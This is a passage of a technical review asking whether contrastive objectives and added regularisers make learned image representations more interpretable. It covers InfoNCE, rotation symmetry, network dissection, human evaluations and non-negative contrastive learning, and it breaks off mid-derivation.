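# Interpretability regularisers in contrastive learning: do contrastive objectives make learned representations more explainable?

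## Contrastive losses, regularisers and what "interpretable" can mean

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on pairs of inputs, some related and some unrelated. Training adjusts the network's weights until related inputs give similar outputs and unrelated inputs give dissimilar ones. For each input, the network computes a list of numbers called a representation, and each entry in the list is a feature, or dimension. The method does not require human labels, and its representations work well for classifying and searching images, among other tasks. However, they are hard to interpret. For example, feature 317 of an image may be large without anyone being able to say what that means.

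Researchers have tried to improve on this by adding constraints to contrastive losses and by adding contrastive terms to models trained on other objectives. To judge whether either approach works, we need to know what a contrastive loss can distinguish and which of several meanings of "interpretable" an author is using.

### One photograph, two crops

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method called SimCLR. It takes two random crops of a photograph, of a dog for instance, then resizes them, distorts their colours and blurs them. The two results form a positive pair, which the network should represent alike. Crops of the other photographs in the same batch, such as one of a car, are the negatives. A batch of 8,192 photographs gives every positive pair 16,382 negatives.

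Each crop passes through two networks. The encoder, a standard image network called ResNet-50, turns it into 2,048 numbers. A much smaller network, the projector, turns those into 128 numbers, and the loss compares crops using only those 128. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projector and keep the encoder.

Discarding the projector after training improves classification, even though it is the layer that training optimises directly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Chen and colleagues found the encoder's output more than 10% better for classification than the projector's. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, found that removing projector layers can raise accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suspected that the projector learns to ignore whatever the distortions change, and so loses information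 that the encoder still holds. They tested this by adding rotations to the distortions and training small networks to predict which of four angles an image had been rotated by. The networks were right 67.6% of the time using the encoder's output and 25.6% using the projector's, compared with 25% by chance. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) offers an information-theoretic analysis of the same gap.

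A constraint on the vectors inside the loss acts on the projector's output, which most users never see. A separate experiment is needed to test whether it also makes the encoder's 2,048 numbers more readable.

The distortions also shape the features. Two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn little else. Chen and colleagues found that with a single kind of distortion, the network could identify positive pairs almost perfectly and still learn poor features. Combining crops with colour distortion removes that shortcut.

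### The InfoNCE loss by hand

The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It amounts to a multiple-choice question: given one view, which of the candidates is its partner? One candidate is the positive and the rest are negatives. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's similarities assign to the right candidate. In the form now usual, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) sets out, the loss with k negatives is

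loss = −log ( exp(s₀/τ) / ( exp(s₀/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₖ/τ) ) )

Here s₀ is the similarity within the positive pair, and s₁ to sₖ are the similarities between the first view and each negative. Each similarity is a cosine, which is the dot product of the two vectors after both are rescaled to length 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. The engineer chooses the temperature τ, and a small τ magnifies differences in similarity.

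Suppose the network has only two features and gives both dog crops the vector (1, 0) and the car crop the vector (0, 1). The positive similarity is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the negative similarity is 0. At temperature 1, the probability of the right partner is e/(e + 1) = 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. A network that gave all three crops the same vector would assign each of the two candidates a probability of 1/2, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With 16,382 negatives, giving every crop the same vector would result in a loss of about 9.7.

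The gradient of the loss explains why people describe contrastive learning as pulling and pushing. At temperature 1, the strength of the pull towards the partner is one minus the probability the network assigns to the right answer, here 0.27. The strength of the push away from each negative is the probability the network assigns to that negative, here also 0.27, so a negative that is already very dissimilar gets hardly any push.

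A network can get better at this matching task while learning worse features. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the vectors to length 1 and used a temperature of 0.1, their network found the right partner 87.8% of the time, and a linear classifier on its features reached 64.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Without the rescaling, the network found the right partner about 92% of the time, but the classifier reached only 57%.

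Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that, with N candidates, log N minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information of the two views, which measures how much one view reveals about the other. If the average loss in the two-candidate example were 0.31, the bound would be 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 (in natural-log units). But the amount of information does not depend on how the features arrange it, and that arrangement is what matters to a person reading them.

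### Regularisers, and where the contrast sits

A regulariser is something added to training on top of the main objective. Its standard purpose is to improve generalisation. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017) defines regularisation as any supplementary technique that aims to improve results on the test set, and *Regularisation in neural networks* (2026) surveys the field in terms of the same aim. Often the regulariser is a penalty, and the total loss is the main loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets the penalty's weight. It can also be a hard constraint, which the network cannot violate.

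An interpretability regulariser has the same mathematical form, but its purpose is to make the features or explanations easier to understand. Neither of the two examples here involves any contrast. Tree regularisation, described in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020), fits a decision tree to the network's predictions and penalises the average number of steps from root to leaf, which steers training towards networks that a short tree can imitate. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) describes a local method, which samples points near each training input, fits a linear approximation to the network's predictions there, and adds the mean squared error of that approximation to the loss.

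A contrastive loss and a regulariser can be combined in two ways. In the first, the main loss is contrastive, and a constraint or penalty is added to make the representation easier to interpret. For example, non-negative contrastive learning forbids feature values below zero. In the second, the main loss is something else, such as classification or input reconstruction, and a contrastive term is added. Temporal sparse autoencoders, which represent a language model's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary, are an example.

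What a comparison can show depends on whether the contrastive loss is the main objective or an added term. Suppose a contrastive network with a penalty has more readable features than the same network without it. Both networks were trained contrastively, so the difference is evidence only about the penalty. To learn whether the contrastive loss contributed, one would have to add the same penalty to a non-contrastive loss and see whether the gain remains. When the contrastive loss is the added term, training with and without it does test its effect, but some of the gain may come from the knowledge used to choose the pairs, such as class labels or the order of events in time.

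Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, come close to supplying the missing control. They train an image classifier with cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, but reserve a block of features for each class and penalise squared activity outside the block for the image's class. Compared with cross-entropy alone, single features respond more consistently to one class and more feature values are zero, with no loss of accuracy. These signs of readability can therefore appear without a contrastive term. The result is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the penalty and the consistency score both use the class labels, so the network is trained on nearly the same thing that the score measures.

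### Why dot products cannot pick out readable axes

In the two-feature example the first feature meant "dog" and the second meant "car". Now turn all the vectors by 45 degrees.

| | Before | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Dog crops | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Car crop | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Dot product, dog with dog | 1 | 1 |
| Dot product, dog with car | 0 | 0 |
| InfoNCE loss at temperature 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
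| Dog vector: sum of absolute values | 1 | 1.41 |
| Dog vector: squared activity on the "car" axis | 0 | 0.5 |

The second feature now has the same value for dogs and cars, and the first has opposite signs for them. Each axis mixes the two concepts, but the dot products and the loss are unchanged.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove the general case in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*. If R is a rotation matrix, then RᵀR is the identity, so the dot product of Ra and Rb is aᵀRᵀRb = aᵀb. Rotating all the features of an optimal network therefore gives another optimal network, and there are infinitely many rotations. The argument applies to any loss that depends only on pairwise dot products or Euclidean distances, provided nothing else restricts the features. Samanta and colleagues extend it to reflections and point out that the supervised contrastive loss, which treats all examples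 with the same label as positives, has the same symmetry.

A loss of this kind cannot favour readable axes over unreadable ones. If individual features of a contrastive network are readable, something other than the loss must have made them so.

The usual test of contrastive features, a linear classifier trained on the frozen features (a linear probe), cannot detect the rotation either. Before the rotation, a probe for dogs can use the weights (1, 0), which score the dog 1 and the car 0. After it, the weights (0.71, 0.71) give the same two scores. In *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023) consider a broader case, in which two solutions may differ by any invertible linear map. A linear probe can compensate for that too by changing its weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier may not give the same results, because stretching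 some directions and squeezing others changes which points are close together. A pure rotation preserves all distances, so even this classifier would not detect it.

The bottom rows of the table indicate that a regulariser must depend on the axes to help, because the dot product does not. Penalising the squared length of the vectors would be useless, since the length is 1 before and after the turn. The sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41, so penalising it favours the original axes. The penalty of Samanta and colleagues also favours them if one reserves the first axis for dogs and the second for cars. A ban on negative values rules out the turned car vector.

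In at least one well-known network, rotating a layer makes its units much harder to interpret. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored each unit of an image network by whether it responds where a given concept appears. They marked the image regions where the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses occurred, and measured the overlap with regions that people had labelled as lamp, wheel, sky and so on. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area. They then applied a random rotation to a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an early image network they had trained to recognise scenes, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotated layer had lost no information, since the next layer could undo the rotation.

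Their network learned from labels, however, and had no symmetric loss at that layer, so something had singled out its axes. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) applies the same kind of scoring to ConvNeXt, a newer image network, and to layers inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50. In both cases, the share of interpretable units instead tends to rise as the rotation moves away from the network's own axes. We therefore can't safely assume that a network's own axes are the interpretable ones, even when the loss allows them to be.

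The symmetry of the loss also does not determine what training will find. In *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Wen and Li (2021) analyse a small network on artificial data, in which each input contains a few meaningful components and a large amount of dense noise. Their contrastive loss uses only dot products, which do not change under rotation. Without distortions, the network learns the noise. If one view hides a random half of the input and the other view hides the remaining half, the noise no longer matches across the pair, and the network provably learns the meaningful, sparse components. Similarly, the units of an AlexNet fired more sparsely when colour distortion was added to training. The units in the theoretical model stay at zero below a threshold, which applies to each axis separately, so a rotation would change their output.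 The architecture and data can therefore favour particular axes even when the loss does not. How far they do so in ordinary contrastive networks is an empirical question.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

Bau and colleagues treat interpretability as a property of single dimensions, where a feature is interpretable if it has a meaning that a person can name, such as "lamp". Scores for this kind of interpretability measure how much a feature overlaps with labelled concepts, or how often the inputs that activate it share a class. These scores are a moderately good substitute for human judgement. When Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most excited the units of AlexNet's fifth layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Both comparisons cover only units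 that people had already found interpretable.

Other authors use "interpretable" to mean that one can explain a particular output. An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each part of an input by its contribution to that output, such as how much each pixel of a photograph contributed to the answer "dog". The map should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes, and legible to a person. A faithful map may be hard to read because it looks like scattered specks, and a tidy outline of the dog may be misleading if the network relied on the grass. Training also affects faithfulness. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) traces poor local explanations to abrupt kinks in an unregularised model, which make a linear approximation less faithful and less stable when the input changes slightly.

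By "interpretable", theorists usually mean identifiable. Wang and colleagues call features identifiable if any two optimal solutions agree up to reordering and rescaling of the dimensions. If the data came from underlying factors, such as an object's position, colour and lighting, theorists also hope that the features match those factors one for one.

Good attribution maps do not imply meaningful dimensions, as the rotation in *Network Dissection* shows. The rotation removes four fifths of the concept detectors, but if we adjust the next layer to undo it, the network still computes the same output for every image. Any attribution method that depends only on the relation between pixels and output must then give the same map as before.

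Recovering the true factors up to a rotation does not make individual dimensions meaningful either. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that a network that minimises InfoNCE recovers the true factors up to a rotation if the factors are spread evenly over a sphere, positive pairs vary equally in every direction, no two settings of the factors produce the same observation, and the number of negatives grows without limit. In their experiments, they scrambled ten known factors with a random network and trained an encoder on the output. In one set-up, with a similarity based on Euclidean distance and no limit on the range of the features, a linear map from the learned features accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the true factors. When they paired single features with single factors, the average correlation was only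 58%, compared with 47% for the scrambled data without an encoder.

Two changes each brought the one-to-one score close to 100%. Measuring similarity by the sum of absolute differences, on data whose positive pairs varied in a matching way, gave 98.6%. The symmetry therefore comes from the dot product or Euclidean distance used inside a contrastive loss and is not inherent to such losses. Keeping the Euclidean similarity but confining the features to a box with sides along the axes gave 99.8%. The loss and the data were both symmetric here, so the gain came from the constraint, although it helped that the true factors also filled a box.

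Features can also be reproducible and still mean little to a person. Zhang and colleagues add a learned weight for each dimension to the dot product, along with a penalty that keeps the dimensions uncorrelated, and prove that under some conditions this makes the solution unique up to signs. When they ranked the dimensions by learned weight, the images that most strongly activated the top ten had more in common than those for the bottom ten, even though the uniqueness result covers both. A dimension may also respond to only one class without matching any single factor. Samanta and colleagues note that in their own method, a feature reserved for one class can mix several attributes of that class.

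The assumptions behind factor recovery tend to fail in practice. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE: Identifying the Gap Between Theory and Practice*, observe that real distortions change some factors far more than others. A tight crop, for example, alters much more than a slight blur. On artificial data in which half the factors varied more within positive pairs than the other half, InfoNCE recovered practically nothing of the more variable half. Their remedy, AnInfoNCE, learns a separate weight for each dimension and recovered both halves. On ImageNet, where the true factors are unknown, they measured how accurately a linear probe could detect each distortion from the encoder's features. Average accuracy rose from 74.4% to 79.3%, which suggests that the features retained more of the factors, but object classification accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%.

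## How readable contrastive features are with no regulariser

Contrastive encoders trained without a regulariser sort images into groups that people can mostly recognise and name, but their individual dimensions are much harder to read. In a 2026 test, people also found features from several widely used encoders trained without class labels harder to understand than features from a network of the same size trained with labels.

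### Predicting clusters from concepts

An ordinary linear probe starts from the features of an image and predicts a concept, such as whether the image shows a dog. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, turned this around. Their probe starts from the concepts present in an image and predicts which part of the representation space the image falls in. The procedure has four steps:

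1. Run a frozen encoder over ImageNet photographs and keep the encoder's output vector for each image.
2. Divide these vectors into 1,000 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups vectors lying close together.
3. Describe each image by a long list of yes-or-no concepts. ImageNet's own labels supply some of them. Classifiers trained on other datasets supply the rest, including objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.
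4. Train a linear model to predict an image's cluster from its concepts, and test it on images held out from training.

The score is the mutual information between clusters and concepts:

information = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts)

The first term is the uncertainty about an image's cluster before we know anything about the image, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know its concepts. The second term is hard to compute exactly, but the linear model's average loss gives an upper limit on it, so the score is a conservative estimate.

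Suppose an encoder forms four equally large clusters: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The initial uncertainty is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the concept list includes colour and shape, the linear model can identify the cluster every time, so the score is 1.39. If the list includes only shape, two clusters always remain possible. The remaining uncertainty is ln 2, so the score is ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Laina and colleagues report a normalised version, which the table below gives on a scale of 0 to 100.

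The same example explains why they reversed the probe. If the four clusters sit at the corners of a square, with the two red clusters diagonally opposite each other, no straight line separates red from blue. A linear probe for colour therefore does badly, even though every cluster has a simple description. The reverse probe succeeds because "red" and "square" together identify one cluster. It also gives a single number for the whole representation, whereas ordinary probes give a separate accuracy for each concept, and hundreds of tasks of different difficulty have no natural average.

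These are some of the ResNet-50 results. MoCo is a family of contrastive methods, while BYOL and DINO use positive pairs but no negatives.

| Encoder | Training | Linear probe accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Reverse-probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | contrastive | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| SimCLR | contrastive | 69.7 | 65.6 |
| DINO | positives only | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| MoCo-v2 | contrastive | 71.1 | 69.0 |
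| BYOL | positives only | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | clustering | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| MoCo-v3 | contrastive | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| OBoW | predicting "visual words" | 73.8 | 71.5 |
| Supervised | class labels | – | 83.2 |

Methods that cluster images during training tended to score higher than others with similar probe accuracy, although a contrastive method tied for the highest score among methods trained without labels. Negatives do not seem to matter much, since MoCo-v3, which uses them, and BYOL, which does not, are only one point apart. The details of the training recipe matter far more. MoCo gained almost 16 points between its first and third versions.

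The supervised network leads by about 12 points partly because the test favours it. It was trained to sort images by ImageNet's labels, which are among the probe's concepts, and the number of clusters equals the number of ImageNet classes. The labels also account for most of the other encoders' scores. With ImageNet labels as the only concepts, MoCo-v3 scored 67.7, and adding any one other group of concepts raised that by at most 1.5 points. So the ranking mostly reflects how closely each encoder's clusters match ImageNet's classes. Four self-supervised encoders kept roughly the same order on scene photographs from another dataset, Places-365, but that comparison left out the supervised network.

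The additional concepts are more useful for explaining particular clusters. For example, MoCo-v2 had two clusters of French horns that could not be distinguished by their ImageNet label. Adding concepts such as "person" and "human hand" helped to distinguish them.

The reverse probe does not test single dimensions. It uses k-means, which depends only on distances, and rotation preserves distances. Apart from the effect of an initial rescaling of each dimension, the probe would therefore give the same score to readable axes and to a rotated version of them.

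### Asking people to recognise the groups

A group of images can make sense to people without matching any concept on a prepared list. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) tested directly whether people could make sense of 3,000 clusters from MoCo-v1 and 3,000 from SeLa, a method that learns by assigning images to clusters. Participants saw ten images from a cluster and two new ones, and chose which of the two belonged with the ten. A cluster's learnability is the share of correct answers, which would be 50% with guessing. To measure describability, the researchers replaced the ten images with a short written description.

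In total, 25,829 participants worked on about 12,000 different tasks. Three people answered each task, which makes about 36,000 judgements.

The researchers grouped the clusters by purity, which is 1 if all the images in a cluster share an ImageNet label and falls as the labels become more mixed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for MoCo at three levels of purity.

| | Purity 0.3–0.4 | Purity 0.5–0.6 | Purity 0.9–1.0 |
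|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability, wrong image chosen at random | 89.8 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| Learnability, wrong image from the most similar cluster | 56.8 | 62.5 | 74.8 |
| Describability, description written by a person | 78.3 | 96.5 | 98.5 |

For comparison, participants scored 99.0% on ImageNet's own classes when they saw examples and 95.6% when they saw the class name. Scores for MoCo's clusters of middling purity were close to these, so a contrastive encoder can form recognisable groups that do not correspond to any one label. SeLa, for instance, separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, which ImageNet's labels do not distinguish.

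The results in the second row are much less impressive. A random wrong image makes the task easy, because someone who sees ten dogs and must choose between a dog and a lorry needs only a rough idea of the group. When the wrong image came from the most similar cluster, accuracy for the least pure clusters was not far above chance. This is probably partly because there are three times as many clusters as ImageNet classes, so several clusters may divide up one concept. Participants could usually recognise a cluster's theme, but they often could not tell the cluster apart from similar ones.

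MoCo and SeLa gave similar results, except that SeLa's least pure clusters were much harder to learn, at 71.8%. The experiment did not include a supervised encoder, so we cannot tell whether labels would have produced more recognisable groups. It also does not explain the individual dimensions, since we can know that one region of a 2,048-dimensional space holds snow leopards without knowing what any single feature means.

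### Counting concept detectors

Network dissection examines single dimensions by looking for units that respond where a labelled concept appears. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) applied it to 12 self-supervised networks from before SimCLR and MoCo. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors compared with supervised networks. The training task influenced which detectors emerged. For example, a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs had no colour.

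Later contrastive training did better on this test. *UniMoCo* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2021) dissected the last convolutional stage of several ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. MoCo-v2, trained without labels, had more concept detectors than a network trained with cross-entropy on all the labels. In networks trained with a form of supervised contrastive loss, the number of detectors generally rose with the share of images that had labels, and with all the labels it again exceeded the number for cross-entropy.

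That last comparison is unusually good evidence for contrastive training, because both networks had the same architecture, images and labels. But MoCo's recipe also includes a projector and its own set of distortions, so the loss may not be responsible for the difference. The number of distinct concepts with a detector also showed no clear trend. It was highest when only 10% of the images had labels, and it did not reliably rise with the number of detectors.

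Detector counts are a rough measure. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that in the original dissection of ResNet, only a small fraction of units passed the 4% overlap threshold, while up to 37 units matched "airplane". A match also does not show that the network uses the unit to recognise airplanes. Testing that requires removing the unit and checking whether recognition gets worse.

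Effects of image distortion during training can also be mistaken for effects of the loss. Wen and Li visualised features from the higher layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Contrastive and supervised features showed similar shapes, but the supervised ones were more colourful. Only the contrastive network had trained with colour distortion, and a contrastive network trained with cropping alone kept a mixture of colour features. The distortion therefore seems to cause the lack of colour. A fair comparison would apply the same distortions to both networks.

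### Do contrastive features carry more attributes?

A stronger claim for contrastive learning is that its features contain information about an object's attributes that supervised features lack. Nissani (2023), in *Contrastive Learning and the Emergence of Attributes Associations*, argued that mildly distorting a handwritten 4 preserves its attributes as well as its identity, so a network that learns to ignore the distortion should represent both.

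Nissani tested this on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and EMNIST, which adds letters. Labelling every image with its attributes would have taken too long, so Nissani defined an attribute as a set of classes. For example, "has one long, nearly vertical stroke" became the set {1, 4, 6, 7, 9}. Ten digits give 1,024 such sets. For each set, Nissani trained a linear classifier on frozen features to decide whether an image belonged to it, and compared its error with the error in identifying the exact digit from the same network's features.

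Compared with how well they named the digit on MNIST, the contrastive features did better on 93% of the sets and the supervised features did worse on 77%. On EMNIST, with 1,000 randomly chosen sets, the figures were 98% and 68%. Nissani concluded that contrastive features carry information about attributes, while supervised features carry "merely class information".

The result does not support that conclusion, because each network was judged against its own error rate in naming digits, which was 1.4% with the contrastive features and 0.9% with the supervised ones. An error of 1.2% on some attribute would count as a success for the contrastive network and a failure for the supervised one. Only a direct comparison of their errors on the same attribute could show which was better.

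Defining attributes as sets of digits is also a problem, because the digit determines every attribute. The supervised features identify the digit correctly 99.1% of the time, so looking up an attribute from the predicted digit would give the wrong answer at most 0.9% of the time. The supervised features therefore contain the information, and the experiment can at most show that it is harder to extract with a single linear boundary. Attributes that vary within a class, such as the slant of a particular 4, would be a better test. Most of the 1,024 sets also have no obvious description.

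In other respects the comparison was reasonably fair. Both networks saw the same data with the same kind of elastic distortion, and Nissani took features from a layer of 400 units in each. But the supervised network minimised squared error, so the losses differed in more than the use of contrast. The contrastive network also trained for 200 epochs on MNIST, while the supervised one trained for 50.

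### Disentanglement without negatives

The factor-recovery theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues relies on a growing number of negatives. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) examines BYOL, SimSiam and Barlow Twins, which use none. It mostly uses artificial images with known factors. In dSprites, for example, a simple shape varies in kind, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.

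Existing disentanglement scores were designed for about ten dimensions, and some are unreliable with 1,000. On one, an untrained network with 1,000 dimensions scored 61.4 on dSprites, close to many trained models with ten. The study introduces a score called MED, which measures the mutual information between each dimension and each factor, and adjusts for how much information all the dimensions together hold about that factor. A dimension scores 1 if it is informative about only one factor, and its score falls as its information spreads more evenly over several. The overall score is an average weighted towards the more informative dimensions.

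The comparison models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, with penalties that favour independent dimensions. On dSprites, the best of these scored 35.8 out of 100, while BYOL scored 31.3, SimSiam 26.5, Barlow Twins 6.0 and the first version of MoCo 4.2. Leaving out negatives cannot by itself explain BYOL's result, since Barlow Twins has none either. BYOL's advantage over MoCo disappeared on Shapes3D, a set of rendered three-dimensional scenes. BYOL scored 6.0 there and MoCo 6.1, compared with 56.1 for the best autoencoder.

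These scores compare contrastive encoders with 1,000 dimensions to autoencoders with ten. A second version of MED keeps only the dimensions that best isolate each factor, two per factor on dSprites. On this version, BYOL scored 53.7, MoCo scored 16.1, and the best autoencoder, now also with 1,000 dimensions, scored 16.6.

This second comparison equalises the number of dimensions but puts the autoencoders at a disadvantage, because they work much better with few dimensions. If we instead compare the selected dimensions with the full ten-dimensional autoencoders, BYOL still scores higher on dSprites (53.7 against 35.8), but the best negative-free method scores lower on Shapes3D (30.0 against 56.1).

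An encoder can thus have a few readable dimensions without being trained to. Finding them required knowing the true factors, however, which are unknown for ordinary photographs. On CelebA, a set of real face photographs, no method scored above 8 on either version.

### Current encoders

The studies so far that measured contrastive encoders all date from 2023 or earlier. Researchers have since turned to larger encoders, many of which learn from images with captions. CLIP, for example, uses a contrastive loss that treats a photograph and its caption as a positive pair, and SigLIP is a related method. DINOv2 and DINOv3 continue the DINO approach and learn from images alone. None of the studies measured a current image-only encoder trained with InfoNCE.

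Single dimensions of these encoders still carry some meaning, but usually less than those of supervised networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tests whether any one dimension can detect a broad category such as primates or furniture, measured by AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). In DINOv2, at least one dimension scored above 0.70 for 9 of 12 categories, compared with 11 of 12 in a supervised network of the same architecture. For primates, the best dimensions of the two networks were about equally good, but 107 dimensions passed 0.70 in the supervised network and only 30 in DINOv2. With hundreds of dimensions, the best one will score somewhat above chance by luck, so the number that pass is more informative than the best score.

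*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores units in CLIP by how similar the images that activate them are, measured with a second encoder. CLIP's own units averaged 0.48 in each of three layers, with hardly any spread. Units of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layers averaged between 0.50 and 0.54 and varied more. This suggests that few of CLIP's own dimensions are specialised. But such scores need to be checked against human judgements, because Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that established interpretability metrics for sparse autoencoders on images correlated neither with one another nor with a score they had validated in a user study.

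Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people understood features instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six vision transformers and selected the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet images. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it responded. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the table, 50 is chance for the clicking task, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were.

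| Encoder | Training | Clicking score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The supervised ViT-B beat all four encoders of its size. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 came last on both measures.

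People found the features of these encoders harder to understand even after a sparse autoencoder had searched for better directions. Unreadable axes cannot explain this gap, because a sparse autoencoder learns its own directions and could find the same ones if we rotated the encoder's features. A regulariser that only fixes the axes may therefore not address this part of the problem.

Contrastive training does not explain the gap either, since the gap also appears in DINOv2 and DINOv3. But the encoders differ in their training data as well as their objectives. Colin and colleagues also used ImageNet both to train the sparse autoencoders and to choose the features, which probably favours networks that learned ImageNet-style categories. The features are not fully reproducible either. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder for CLIP from a different random start, only 50% of its features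 had a close match, compared with 80% for ViT-B. Both supervised networks still came out ahead when the analysis included only matched features.

People tended to understand an encoder better when its features were more local, meaning that each response was concentrated in a small part of the image. Across the six encoders, the rank correlation between locality and the clicking score was 0.91. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which encoders people understood best. DINOv3, whose training objective explicitly promotes local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. With only six encoders, locality could be a proxy for some other property, and testing it properly would require training the same encoder with and without a locality term.

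## Non-negative contrastive learning

A dot product stays the same when all the features rotate together, so a contrastive loss can't favour particular axes unless something is added to it. Researchers at Peking University have proposed two such additions. Tri-factor contrastive learning, by Zhang and colleagues, gives each dimension its own weight in the dot product. Non-negative contrastive learning, which Wang and colleagues published a year later, requires feature values to be zero or above. Each method has a single best solution under certain conditions, but only non-negativity gives a reason to expect individual features to be meaningful.

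### Weighting the dimensions

Tri-factor contrastive learning multiplies each term of the dot product by a weight before adding the terms up:

similarity = s₁f₁(x)f₁(x′) + s₂f₂(x)f₂(x′) + … + sₖfₖ(x)fₖ(x′)

The network learns the weights, which cannot be negative, along with the features. A penalty pushes the average product of any two different features towards 0 and the average square of each feature towards 1.

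Fixing the axes requires both the weights and the penalty. Without the penalty, the network could make a feature larger and its weight smaller, so the weights would have no fixed meaning and the features could again be rotated freely. The penalty alone does not fix the axes because features that satisfy it still satisfy it after any rotation.

Together they make the loss change under rotation when the weights differ. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.5 and two identical dog crops both have the vector (1, 0). Their similarity is 0.9. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and the similarity falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If both weights were 0.9, the similarity would stay at 0.9. The uniqueness theorem of Zhang and colleagues therefore assumes that no two of the optimal weights are equal. The theorem does not determine the sign of each feature, so they choose a reference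 image for each dimension and fix the sign of its value.

They checked the theorem by factorising a large random matrix ten times with and without the weights. The average Euclidean distance between the solutions was 101.8 without the weights and 0 with them. This confirms the algebra, but the experiment doesn't show whether two trained networks would reach the same solution. They computed the solutions directly because training a network rarely reaches the exact optimum.

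The learned weights identify useful dimensions. In image retrieval on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the 50 dimensions with the largest weights did about as well as all 512. Ordinary linear probing accuracy hardly changed. With SimCLR, it rose from 73.5% to 74.1% on ImageNet-100 and fell from 60.2% to 59.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

The retrieval test compared these top dimensions with randomly chosen dimensions of an ordinary contrastive network, which is a weak baseline. A stronger baseline would rotate the ordinary features onto their principal axes, the directions in which their values are largest on average, and keep the top few. At the optimum of the loss that Zhang and colleagues analyse, this would recover the same axes in the same order without changing the training.

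A unique, ordered feature can still be impossible to interpret. The optimal features here are eigenvectors of a very large matrix, and Wang and colleagues point out that eigenvectors usually have non-zero values, some positive and some negative, for almost every image. A feature that is 0.3 for dogs, −0.2 for lorries and 0.1 for bridges may be reproducible, but nobody could say what it represents.

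### Contrastive learning as matrix factorisation

The case for non-negativity rests on an equivalence proved by HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. Their spectral contrastive loss is a close relative of InfoNCE:

loss = −2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

The first average is over positive pairs (x, x⁺) and the second is over independently drawn pairs (x, x⁻). The loss is low when positive pairs have large dot products and unrelated pairs have dot products near zero.

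Now imagine a table with a row and a column for every possible crop of every possible photograph. The entry for crops x and x′ is

A(x, x′) = P(x, x′) / √(P(x)P(x′))

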